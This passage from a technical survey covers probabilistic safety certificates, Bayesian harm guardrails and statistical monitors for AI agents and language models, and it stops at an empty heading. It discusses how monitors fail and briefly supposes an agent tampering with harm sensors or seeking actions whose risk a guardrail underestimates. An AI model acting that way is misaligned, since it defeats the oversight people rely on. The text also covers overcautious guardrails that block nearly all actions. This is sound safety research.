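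They consider a system that has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. For a required success probability p, their certificate is a function V of the state such that

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state x;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state x;
- at every state x outside the target where V(x) is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

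For p = 0.9 the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 10, and by Ville's inequality V reaches it with probability at most 1/10. Multiplying V by 1 − p gives an ordinary barrier certificate with a starting value of at most 1 − p. V must also fall by a fixed amount on average, which is stricter than the drift condition. A nonnegative quantity cannot do that forever, so with probability one the system either arrives at the target or crosses the threshold, and it arrives safely with probability at least p. The guarantee ends on arrival, much as Prajna's did when the spring came close to the origin.

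A program searches for the controller and V together by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains both networks on a finite set of states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. The verifier then tries to prove that the conditions hold at all states. If it finds a state where one of them may fail, it adds that state to the set, and the learner trains again. The loop ends when the verifier completes a proof or time runs out.

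There are infinitely many states, and the verifier can check only finitely many. It lays a grid over the state space so that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and at the grid points it demands a margin:

expected next value of V < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants, or upper limits on how fast a function changes, for the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. The constant K comes from comparing a grid point with a state within distance τ of it. Between the two, V at the present state differs by at most L_V τ. The controller's action differs by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state therefore differs by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The two bounds on the change in V add up to τK, so a margin of τK at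 the grid points ensures that V also falls on average at every state between them.

If L_V is 5, L_f is 1 and L_π is 2, then K is 20, and a grid with τ = 0.001 needs a margin of 0.02. Halving τ halves the margin but multiplies the number of grid points by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in a drone's 12-dimensional state space. Žikelić and colleagues therefore penalise large Lipschitz constants during training, so that a coarser grid is enough. The expected value of V is also hard to compute, because no simple formula gives the average of a neural network's output over random noise. The verifier divides the noise into small ranges, bounds V from above in each, and averages these bounds, weighted by the probability of each range.

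One benchmark is an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep upright while noise disturbs its state. The loop certified that the pendulum reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 92.1%, with no limit on how long it takes. An earlier type of certificate, which proves arrival first and considers the unsafe states only afterwards, gave 47.9%. The loop also certified 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. Each figure is the highest probability the program could prove within three hours, so the true probabilities may be higher. Both networks had only two hidden layers of 128 units.

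Finding a certificate also depends on the quality of the controller. Žikelić and colleagues repeated the experiments with barely trained controllers. With the controller fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also change the controller, it certified 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum.

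*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) applies the same loop to controllers assembled from simpler ones. Zhi and colleagues add simulations to the loop to estimate the system's chance of staying safe. During training they penalise the gap between this estimate and the certificate's bound, which tightened their bounds by up to 47.5%. An inaccurate simulation cannot make a bound false, because the verifier still has to prove every condition.

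### The slope that nobody modelled

All these proofs assume that the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise are known. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption, using the example of a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target. At each step the robot moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The distance is then a certificate that the robot reaches its target with probability one.

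Suppose the ground slopes between distances 7 and 3. The slope makes the robot slip more often, most of all at distance 5. On the steepest slope allowed, the robot slips at distance 5 with probability 1 and never gets past it. The proof for flat ground remains correct, but the probability of reaching the target on this slope is zero.

An engineer who cannot trust her model can estimate the chances from observations. For the particle, she records the fraction of N steps that go up. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true chance of a step up exceeds that fraction by more than √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) with probability at most β. She adds this margin to the fraction and uses the certificate for the resulting upper limit, because that certificate is also valid for every smaller chance. The table shows the results for β = 1% when 40% of the observed steps go up.

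| Steps observed | Upper limit on the chance of a step up | Bound on the chance of ever reaching +10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.552 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.448 | 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.415 | 3.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.405 | 2.1% |

If the true chance is 0.4, the escape probability is 1.7%, and the bound approaches 1.7% as data accumulate. But 100 observations are too few to exclude a chance of 0.5 or more, at which escape is certain, so they give no useful bound.

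### Two layers of probability

With a bound of this kind, the escape probability is at most p, with confidence 1 − β over the data. In the third row of the table, β is the 1% chance that the 10,000 observed steps included so few upward ones that the upper limit is too low, and p is the 3.3% bound on the chance that the particle reaches +10 when the limit is right. If the limit is too low, the engineer has no bound on the escape probability.

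A designer can combine the error probability β from the data with the escape bound p if she fixes p in advance and deploys the system only when the data support that p. Before she collects data, the chance that she deploys a system that then escapes is at most β + p. Reducing β from 1% to one in a million multiplies the margin by only √3, or about 1.7, whereas reducing the margin by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as much data.

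In the particle example, Hoeffding's inequality needs independent observations. Data from machines often violate this condition in ways that are easy to overlook. In the factory where a tenth of the machines fail on every run, 10,000 runs of one machine count as a single observation of the factory. A drone's consecutive steps are also dependent, because each begins where the last one ended, so sampling methods commonly draw separate transitions or separate runs.

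The particle also has the same chance of a step up at every position, so each observation is informative about all of them. In general, the chances vary from state to state. Scenario methods impose a requirement on a finite random sample of cases instead of on all of them. They can fit a certificate to sampled transitions by requiring the drift condition to hold with a margin at the sampled states. The margin has to cover the states in between, as τK does on the verifier's grid, but L_f is now an assumption about physics that the engineer has not modelled. If she samples the robot only at distances above 7 and below 3, she will see only flat ground, and she can account for the gap only with a correct limit on how fast the slipping chance can change.

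Kernel embedding methods also depend on smoothness. They estimate the distribution of the next state as a weighted combination of observed next states, giving the most weight to transitions that began near the current state. The certificate must then satisfy the drift condition for every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate. How large that distance must be depends on how smoothly the true transition probabilities vary with the current state.

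Sampling cannot protect against changes in the dynamics after the data are collected. If an engineer samples a robot's motion on dry ground and the ground then freezes, the 1 − β confidence does not cover the robot's motion on ice.

### Ten thousand simulated runs

An engineer can avoid the smoothness assumption by sampling whole runs. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, do this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They need only a simulator that produces independent runs and reports a cost at every step. They fit a region of states to the runs, discard the k runs out of N that break the safety limit, and use a theorem from scenario optimisation to bound the chance that a new run breaks it. For a region with at most five adjustable parameters, the bound on this chance is

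( k + L + √(L² + 2kL) ) / N, where L = ln(1/β).

The main example is an agent that has to reach a goal without crossing an elliptical forbidden area. Based on 10,000 simulated runs, the probability that a run of the well-trained controller stays within the safety limit is at least 0.997, with 99.999% confidence. For a controller with a fifth of the training, the lower bound is 0.333. By the formula, a bound of 0.997 corresponds to three bad runs out of 10,000.

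An agent can spend two steps in the forbidden area and still pass, because each step there adds a penalty of 10, later steps count for less, and a run passes if its total penalty is at most 20. The fitted region for the good controller included 2,431 states inside the forbidden area, whereas a barrier certificate would have to separate the region from that area. Most of the guarantee seems to come from counting runs, since an ordinary binomial bound for three bad runs in 10,000 gives 0.998 without any region. The guarantee covers only one run of fixed length, in the simulator and from the same starting distribution.

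Žikelić and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that estimate at every state whether the next action is safe. Each estimate has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up over the states the system visits, so over a long run the guarantee disappears. A certificate for the whole state space avoids this problem because the engineer accepts the error probability β only once, when she collects the data.

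### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed that developers should give quantitative guarantees for advanced AI systems, as engineers already do for some safety-critical machines. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues summarise the design's three parts in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). A world model describes how actions lead to outcomes, a safety specification identifies unacceptable states, and a verifier program checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. Dalrymple also set up a research programme on this design, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

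The learner and verifier loop has all three parts. For the pendulum, the world model is the equation of motion with its noise, the specification is the set of unsafe states, and the verifier is the program that checks the grid. But nobody has an equation of motion for the world a general AI agent would act in. The proposal therefore allows the world model to be a probability distribution over many hypotheses that explain the data, and the guarantee to be probabilistic or to hold only in the limit of unlimited data.

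Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether and how the programme can succeed. Their paper concerns the verifier when the true world model is unknown. They allow harm to be any event that either happens or does not, and leave open how to produce data about it.

### Why the true theory keeps a minimum share

In this setting, a theory assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything so far. The engineer has a finite or countable list of theories and gives each one a prior, which is its share of her belief before she sees any data. After each observation she updates these shares by Bayes' rule to get each theory's posterior. One theory on the list is true, but she does not know which.

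Let π be the true theory's prior and w(t) its posterior after t observations. For each possible next observation z, let q(z) be the probability that the true theory gives it, and let m(z) be the average of the probabilities that all the theories give it, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule,

w(t+1) = w(t) × q(z)/m(z).

Define M(t) = π/w(t), the prior divided by the posterior. M starts at 1, is never negative, and changes by the factor m(z)/q(z) at each observation. Observations really do occur with the probabilities q(z), so the expected factor is

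the sum of q(z) × m(z)/q(z) = the sum of m(z) ≤ 1,

where both sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. M is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, and it reaches 1/δ exactly when w(t) falls to δπ. So the true theory's posterior ever falls to δ times its prior with probability at most δ.

For a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the posterior stays above 0.0005 forever with probability at least 95%. M is also the wealth of a gambler who bets against the true theory by spreading her money over all the theories on the list in proportion to their priors. Darling and Robbins did the same with alternatives for the coin.

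Bengio and colleagues give a worst-case example in which the limit is nearly exact. The list contains the true theory, with prior 0.01, and one rival. The first observation is certain to be a 1 under the rival but has a 5% chance of being a 1 under the true theory. The two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the 1 appears, the true theory's posterior drops to 0.000505 and stays there, because no later observation distinguishes the theories.

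### From theories to a bound on harm

With probability 95%, then, the true theory's posterior always stays above 0.0005. While it does, the true chance of harm from any proposed action is at most the largest chance given by any theory above that threshold. The example below has four theories about one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9499 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.049 | 2% |
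| C | 0.001 | 60% |
| D | 0.0001 | 100% |

The engineer may ignore D, which is below the cutoff, but she has to keep C, so her bound is 60%. The posterior-weighted average over all four theories is only 0.26%. With the 60% bound, she gives up an almost harmless action if A is true, but the average is too low by a factor of more than 200 if C is true.

The bound holds simultaneously for every step and every action, so a user can apply it before each decision without correcting for repeated looks. It does not assume independence, and the agent may choose its actions based on the full history. It covers only the harm from the next action, so risks from successive actions still add up.

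Bengio and colleagues also analyse independent observations from one fixed distribution. In that setting, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, by a theorem Doob published in 1949. They pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, and prove that after enough observations its chance of harm is at least the true one. In the table this theory is B, which would give a bound of 2%. However, the engineer cannot tell when she has enough observations, and if C is true she does not have enough yet.

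The first difficulty with the 95% bound is that it requires assuming a minimum prior for the true theory, which is unknown. With a million equally likely theories, the threshold is 0.00000005, and a theory falls below it only once the data have cut its probability to a twentieth of its prior. Theories that make the same predictions as the true one about every observation, and differ only about harm, never lose probability relative to it, so one such theory can block a harmless action forever.

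The proof does not apply if the true theory is not on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior of each then swings from almost 0 to almost 1 and back, infinitely often. A guardrail that considered only theories whose posterior exceeded a threshold would keep switching which of the two it excluded.

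A further problem arises if the agent can tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which "harm" means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that a sensor has recorded harm. Both theories make the same predictions until the sensor first fails, so earlier data cannot be used to distinguish them. If the threshold for keeping a theory is low enough, both are very likely to remain under consideration until that failure. The guardrail can block the first tampering attempt if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the records would be evidence against the first theory, which is the one the engineer needs.

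### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. All 1,024 possible lists have the same prior probability. The agent prefers arms with a high expected reward and learns about the hidden list from the rewards it receives. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. Before each pull, a guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a threshold.

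The guardrail based on the Bayesian bound replaces the cutoff of 0.0005 with a parameter α. It keeps a theory in the set if the theory's posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that uses the simple average over theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail using the simple average had no explosions at strict thresholds and many at loose ones.

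The proof covers only part of this range of α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee for α above 1/1,024. For larger α, the estimate was still at least as high as the true chance of an explosion far more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large, so the good overall record came mostly from the less dangerous arms.

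This problem had about a thousand theories, few enough for a computer to update every posterior exactly. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. They list the consequences as open problems. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, and Ville's inequality does not protect against errors in the posterior.

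### Two continuations in 2026

To limit overcaution, the 2024 paper suggested a mentor who shows the agent harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent that passes control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes it risky to optimise. The agent uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every theory that a computer could run. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks to zero, and that the agent's own optimising never triggers any given event with a short description before a mentor does. If the world is computable, the universal prior includes the true theory. However, no program can calculate the prior exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

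Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take a different approach to the same guardrail. They plan to train one large network, the Predictor, to approximate the average over all theories weighted by their posteriors. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much, compared with giving no answer. They examine whether training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm.

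The argument groups all possible Predictors by their distance from the exact average. If at most a fraction R of randomly initialised networks at each distance are dangerous, and training raises this fraction by at most a factor of C, then the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, summed over all distances, is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

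Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They expect C to be moderate because the training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They concede that one formal version of this training requirement is hard to check from a Predictor's behaviour. They also list only the requirements for preparing the training data, not a finished algorithm.

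In the 2024 bound, the 5% was the chance of misleading observations, and the bound applied to harm under the true theory. The 2026 guarantee instead covers the randomness of training and measures harm by the posterior average. In the table of four theories, a perfect Predictor would report a 0.26% chance of harm, although the action causes harm 60% of the time if C is the true theory. The 2026 paper places such honest mistakes from a lack of data outside its scope.

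## Anytime-valid monitoring of AI models, 2021 to 2026

An engineer who cannot model a system can still monitor it by recording its results. For a language model, the record consists of its outputs and, for some of them, a judgment of whether the output was correct. Since 2021, statisticians have applied confidence sequences and betting tests to such records.

### Harm and mere change

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed an early monitoring method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). The data a model receives in use nearly always differ from its training data, but many of the differences do no harm. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images that differ measurably from the old ones but that the model reads just as well. A test for change in the images would still raise an alarm. Their method instead tests the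 claim that the model's error rate has risen by no more than a tolerance set by the user. It computes a confidence sequence for the error rate in use and raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the old error rate plus the tolerance.

Suppose a model's error rate was 10% before deployment and its owner tolerates an increase of up to 5 percentage points. If the error rate is now 22%, the lower bound of a 95% confidence sequence of the Darling and Robbins type passes 15% after about 500 labelled cases, which triggers an alarm. If the error rate is now 12%, the probability of ever triggering an alarm is at most 5%.

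Such a sequence tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so earlier good performance can hide a recent decline. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then rises to 22%, the alarm sounds after about 11,000 more cases.

### Three promises that sound alike

The owner of a monitor may want few alarms on good runs, few missed harmful runs, or a low rate of harm among the outputs that reach users. Limiting false alarms and missed harmful runs does not limit the rate of harm among those outputs unless one also knows how often the system goes wrong. Suppose a monitor stops 5% of good runs and misses 20% of harmful ones. If 1% of 10,000 runs are harmful, 9,405 good runs and 20 harmful ones get through, so 0.2% of the runs that get through are harmful. If 30% are harmful, 6,650 good runs and 600 harmful ones get through, and the rate is 8.3%.

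Each guarantee is also easy to meet in a useless way. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, one that always raises an alarm misses nothing, and a model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method limits false alarms but does not cap the number of errors that occur before the alarm.

### Will this run succeed?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searches and calculations. A verifier is a second model that scores the work after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) turns these scores into a test that can stop a run early. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer.

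Stopping a run when the verifier puts its chance of success below 5% can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even if the verifier's probabilities are right. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, the verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Fewer than 1% of all runs would succeed, but about half of those are in the low-scoring group, so the rule stops about half of the successful runs.

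E-valuator computes a density ratio, which is the probability of the scores so far among runs that end in failure divided by their probability among runs that end in success. Suppose the first score is low in 50% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones. A low score gives a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a high score gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This is Wald's likelihood ratio, except that the probability of each score may depend on all earlier scores. If the run is going to succeed, the expected ratio is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, and the ratio is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that stops a run when the ratio reaches 20 stops at most 5% of successful runs. No other e-process has a higher expected logarithm when the run is going to fail.

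The two distributions are unknown, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, it fits a simple classifier that predicts success from the scores so far. The estimated ratio is the odds of failure given the scores, divided by the odds of failure overall. If 57% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, those odds are 4 and about 0.754, so the ratio is about 5.3.

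The guarantee no longer holds when the ratios are estimated from past runs. Suppose low scores occur in 20% of successful runs but the past runs happened to show 10%. The estimated ratio is then 5 after a low score and 0.56 after a high one, and its expected value for a successful run is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.56, or about 1.44. Because this exceeds 1, the gambler gains on average by betting against a true claim. The classifiers for successive steps are also fitted separately, so their estimates may not form a single martingale.

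Sadhuka and colleagues therefore replace the threshold of 20. They set aside another group of past runs and record the highest value the estimated ratio reached in each successful run. The new threshold is one of these values, chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the past runs, the monitor stops at most a fraction α of future successful runs. To hold the overall probability of stopping a successful run to 5%, they use α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which requires at least 116 successful past runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never stops a run.

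The repair bases the guarantee on a calibrated threshold instead of Ville's inequality. Ville's inequality needs no past runs if the ratio is exact, but the calibrated threshold requires past and future successful runs to come from the same distribution, including their lengths. The guarantee would hold for any score, even a bad one, because calibration only counts how often past runs crossed the threshold. Martingale theory now serves to pick a statistic that grows quickly when a run is failing.

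The experiments used three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions, with verifiers that were only moderately good at telling right runs from wrong ones. The results below are for HotpotQA, whose questions need several look-ups, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
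| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The variant based on Ville's inequality exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on four of the six sets, and Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratio are the likely cause. E-valuator stayed within the limit on all six.

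Early stopping also saves computation, though not always much. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's correct answers with 84% of the text. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well. On the most favourable set, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the text.

### A single threshold does nearly as well

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit on average over the possible sets of past runs. With 99 safe past runs and a limit of 5%, it picks the highest threshold that would have raised an alarm on at most four of them. The second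 method uses an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. It keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small fraction of the possible sets of past runs, so it sets a lower threshold.

Besides wrong answers on MATH, their tests covered conversations in which people tried to talk a model into harmful replies, and FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges. On MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.

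| Monitor | False alarms | Failures caught | Time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line, conformal risk control | Within the limit on average | More than the cautious line on MATH; among the most on FineHarm | Earliest, after about half the output on MATH |
| One line, upper confidence bound | Within the limit | Level with calibrated E-valuator on MATH; among the most on FineHarm | Almost as early |
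| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | Within the limit | Most on the harmful conversations | Later |
| E-valuator, Ville's threshold | Over the limit for Mistral at 5% and 10% | Most on MATH at strict limits | Later |

Differences between the verifiers probably explain much of the apparent conflict with the HotpotQA results, where a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. When the latest score already separates good runs from bad ones, the history of scores adds little. Every monitor caught nearly all failures on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for this task, but less than 80% on the harmful conversations. On Mistral's mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate model. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the monitors then caught about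 half of the failures, compared with over 90% with the verifier.

Schirmer and colleagues average the time of alarm only over the failures that each monitor catches, so a monitor can rank as slower because it catches more failures. Suppose one monitor catches five failures halfway through the output, and another catches the same five at the same point and three more at the very end. The second monitor is better, but its average alarm comes 69% of the way through the output, against 50% for the first.

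A threshold on the score can also limit missed failures if it is set to the lowest value that would have caught enough past failed runs. False alarms then rise, and they rose more for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues write that E-valuator cannot offer this guarantee, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could swap the two hypotheses. The swap works, but the monitor then clears runs instead of raising alarms. The null hypothesis becomes that the run will fail, and the inverted ratio grows when the run looks successful. If the ratio crosses its threshold, the monitor clears the run, and it clears at most 5% of failing runs. All other runs remain suspect to the end. The user misses few failures but gets no early warning, because a failing run looks the same as a successful one that has not yet been cleared.

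### When may a model answer?

Unlike these two monitors, the method in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) bounds the rate of harm, by deciding which answers to release. The paper's example is a hospital that runs its own medical language model and updates it weekly. An automatic check flags answers with wrong dosages, contraindications or guideline citations, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to be flagged.

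The system scores its confidence in each answer by how often the model gives the same answer when asked five times. For each of 15 possible thresholds for this score, it tests the claim that at least 5% of the answers released at that threshold fail the check. The model may answer only after the data refute the claim that it is unacceptable, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the model is acceptable until the data refute it.

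A separate gambler bets against the claim for each threshold. An answer below the threshold leaves her wealth unchanged. An answer above it multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.05λ if it passes the check and by 1 − 0.95λ if it fails, where λ is her betting fraction. The system limits λ to about 0.53, so a pass raises her wealth by at most 2.6% and a failure reduces it by at most half. If the claim is true, her wealth is a test supermartingale. To limit the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold to 2.5%, the system certifies a threshold only when its gambler's wealth reaches 600. It then releases answers at the most permissive certified threshold, or none if no threshold is certified.

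The guarantee requires a safe threshold to stay safe. Suppose 3% of the answers at some threshold fail, its gambler reaches 600, and the system certifies the threshold. The next weekly update then raises the failure rate to 12%. Ville's inequality limits the chance of certifying a threshold while it is unsafe, but this one was safe when the system certified it. In the basic version the certificate is permanent, so the system keeps releasing answers at more than twice the permitted failure rate.

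Khosravi and Huo therefore also offer a version that cancels all certificates on dates fixed in advance and restarts the betting. After each restart, the system needs 100 to 400 answers before it can certify a threshold again. The condition must still hold between restarts, unless the user declares in advance how far the failure rate may drift, in which case that drift is added to the bound. Even with perfect stability, the bound on the observed failure rate is 5% plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

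Their own data show that the condition is hard to meet. They retrained a mathematics model eight times while it was in use, and the most permissive safe threshold fell three times, so the theorem in its strict form did not apply. Even so, no run went over its budget.

In 480 replays of eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the system never exceeded its budget. It released about 53% of answers on average, at budgets between 5% and 25%. With models that kept learning during use, it had no violations in 100 replays and released at least half of the answers. Those 100 replays reshuffle five recorded streams, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 separate deployments. Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders. The system again had no violations in 160 replays, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 cases. These results contradict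 Khosravi and Huo's claim in their abstract that the system never refuses every question. Among the methods that never shut down completely, the one with the fewest violations exceeded its budget in 81 of the 160 replays.

### An audit with two opposed claims

A low average failure rate can hide a group of questions on which the model does poorly. Practitioners look for such groups with small test sets, often of 10 to 50 cases, and choose each case based on the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what one can conclude from such a search.

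In this audit, a failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a given share of all queries (5% in the experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a target. The audit tests two claims. The first, in the model's favor, is that no failure mode exists. The second, made by the auditor, is that from some point on, every subgroup she picks will be a failure mode.

Suppose she is testing the claim that the model scores at least 83% on every subgroup, and she bets on 73%. She picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, has someone score the answer, and updates a likelihood ratio. A wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.27/0.17, about 1.59, and a right one by 0.73/0.83, about 0.88. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1 for every subgroup, so she can choose the subgroups she suspects and stop whenever she likes. If she has found a subgroup with a score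 of 58%, she needs about 25 cases for the ratio to reach 20.

She usually has to find it first, and she loses money on the bets she makes while searching. The best version of the test sets aside part of her starting money for a new series of bets at each step, so that later series do not start with the earlier losses. It also adjusts the assumed score as she learns.

Zhou and colleagues report that their tests can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. In their experiment with science questions, they made a simulated model fail on chemistry. An auditor who already knew which group was failing needed 15 to 25 observations to confirm the failure, while an auditor who had to find the failing group needed more.

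They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, above the 83% target, but agreement varied from 58% to 100% between categories. The learning auditor received only a numerical representation of each query, but it came to sample most often from the categories where the system did worst.

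An auditor who finds no failure modes cannot quite conclude that the model is sound. If the test rejects her claim, this means only that her picks do not all turn out to be failure modes, which may be the fault of her search. An auditor who asks only about biology will pass a model that fails on chemistry, even if the statistics are correct. In the science experiment, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models with a real failure mode.

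Zhou and colleagues prove that the two claims become exact opposites if the search is strong enough that, whenever a failure mode exists, the scores of the subgroups the auditor picks eventually settle below the target. In the limit of an unlimited search budget, a pass then shows that the model has no failure mode. Methods that keep sampling every kind of question can meet this condition in theory. But the condition only concerns what happens eventually, so an auditor with 200 cases cannot use it to determine whether her search has reached that point.

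They also prove that she cannot usefully test her own claim before a budget she sets in advance has run out. Until then, the next pick might find the failure, so any valid test is no more likely to reject a false claim than a true one. In practice, she starts betting against her claim only when the budget is spent. In the experiment without a failure mode, the better searchers took longer to pass the model, because they kept returning to its weakest subjects, where the scores were closest to the target.

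### Which system offers what

| Method | Few false alarms | Few missed failures | Bounded rate of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence sequence on the error rate (2021) | Yes, over unlimited time | No | No |
| E-valuator | Yes, for each run | Only with the hypotheses swapped | No |
| One line on the verifier's score | Yes, for each run | Yes, with a different line | No |
| Conformal Selective Acting | No | No | Yes, among released answers |
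| Adaptive auditing | Yes, few false reports of a failure mode | Only if the search is strong enough | No |

The confidence sequence's 5% error probability covers the whole life of the monitor, while E-valuator's 5% applies to each successful run, so its owner should expect up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 successful runs.

### Labels that are late, costly or wrong

All these methods need a judgment of whether an output was good. That judgment may come months later, take an expert's time, or come from another model that makes errors.

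E-valuator and the single line need verdicts only for past runs. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred were enough, after which the monitor relies on the verifier's scores. Both methods assume that new runs resemble the old ones. If the agent or its tasks change, the owner needs new verdicts to learn that the threshold is out of date. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid that assumption by using verdicts from the period of use, but their alarm cannot sound before those verdicts arrive. Schirmer and colleagues mention later work that tracks the error rate without labels, which requires some other signal of error.

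Khosravi and Huo want every answer checked, including those the system withholds, because only answers that the current threshold blocks provide evidence about a more permissive one. If the checks arrive late, the bets are also placed late, and the system keeps releasing answers under the old certificate until it can certify a new threshold. If checking every answer is impractical, the system can check a random share and weight each result accordingly. Checking one answer in ten preserves the guarantee but makes the expected wait for certification up to ten times as long. The sample has to be random because checking only the answers that are easy to check would bias the bets.

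Wrong verdicts are a harder problem. Suppose 10% of the past runs that E-valuator treats as successful were really failures. These runs raise the threshold, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor becomes much weaker. With α at 4.5%, at most 4.5% of the supposed successes can lie above the threshold. Even if all of those were mislabelled failures, the monitor would stop only 45% of such failures. A lenient judge weakens Conformal Selective Acting more directly. If a judging model misses half of all bad answers, a certified rate of 5% allows a true rate of 10%. Khosravi and Huo restrict their guarantee to harms that the automatic check detects, and leave extending it to judges that make mistakes as an open problem.

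Auditors deal with the cost by labeling the cases where they expect the model to fail. This works well for finding failures, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the model fails overall, because the cases are not typical. An owner who wants both the failures and an overall rate must also pay for a random sample.

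## Testing a barrier certificate on the running system, October 2026

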